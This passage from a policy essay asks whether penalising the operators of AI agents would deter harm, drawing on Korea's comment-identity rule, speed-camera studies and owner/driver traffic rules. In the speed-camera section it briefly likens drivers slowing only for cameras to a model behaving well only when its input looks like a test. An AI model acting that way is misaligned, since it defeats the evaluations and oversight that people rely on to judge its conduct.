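Nobody seems to have measured how real operators respond to penalties for what their agents do, so the nearest evidence is about people. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. Users could still use a pseudonym, but the authorities could identify them. The communications regulator reported that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two Korean services. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding no clear evidence that it had reduced illegal posts.

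The result is discouraging for designs that rely on identity alone, and the effect on agents might be even smaller, because operators control their agents less fully than commenters control what they write. But a fall of 0.9 percentage points in one year, without a comparison group, is weak evidence about cause. Many large Korean sites had already asked for national registration numbers, so the rule may not have made commenters much easier to trace. A rule for agents like MJ Rathbun would start with almost no identification in place. The Korean rule also left ordinary insults unlikely to be punished, and identifying people deters them only if consequences are likely to follow.

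Speed cameras come closer to a penalty that passes through an owner, because they photograph the number plate and in many places the fine goes to the vehicle's registered owner. *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson, Willis and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 35 studies. The share of vehicles over the limit fell by 14% to 65% compared with roads without cameras, and crashes near cameras fell by 8% to 49%. The studies were of moderate quality at best, but nearly all found reductions.

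Speed-camera fines are usually small. They work because a camera catches a large share of offenders and the plate leads to an address, so detection and attribution, as used in the deterrence condition, are both high. Agents could have something like a number plate if services required a binding. Detection is harder to copy, because a radar can measure speed, but a person may need time to decide whether a blog post is defamatory or a piece of code is malicious. Drivers can also slow down for the camera and speed up afterwards, much as a model may behave well only when its input looks like a test.

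The comparison is weakest on whether penalizing one party changes what another does, because the owner of a car is usually also the driver. Most of the effect therefore comes from people who control their own speed, and the review does not separate out cars driven by someone else. An owner who wasn't driving can ask the driver to pay the fine, or refuse to lend the car again. The operator of an agent can't pass the fine on to the agent and has to change its instructions, its permissions or how often it runs.

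Some traffic laws distinguish between a car's owner and its driver. New York City fines the owner $50 whoever was driving, but puts no points on the owner's licence. In Britain the registered keeper must name the driver, who then takes the penalty, and a keeper who fails to do so can receive six points, twice the usual number for speeding. A similar rule for agents could require the registered operator to hand over the logs and name whoever controlled the agent, with a heavier penalty for refusing. Straw principals now have little reason to say who paid them, and this rule would give them one.
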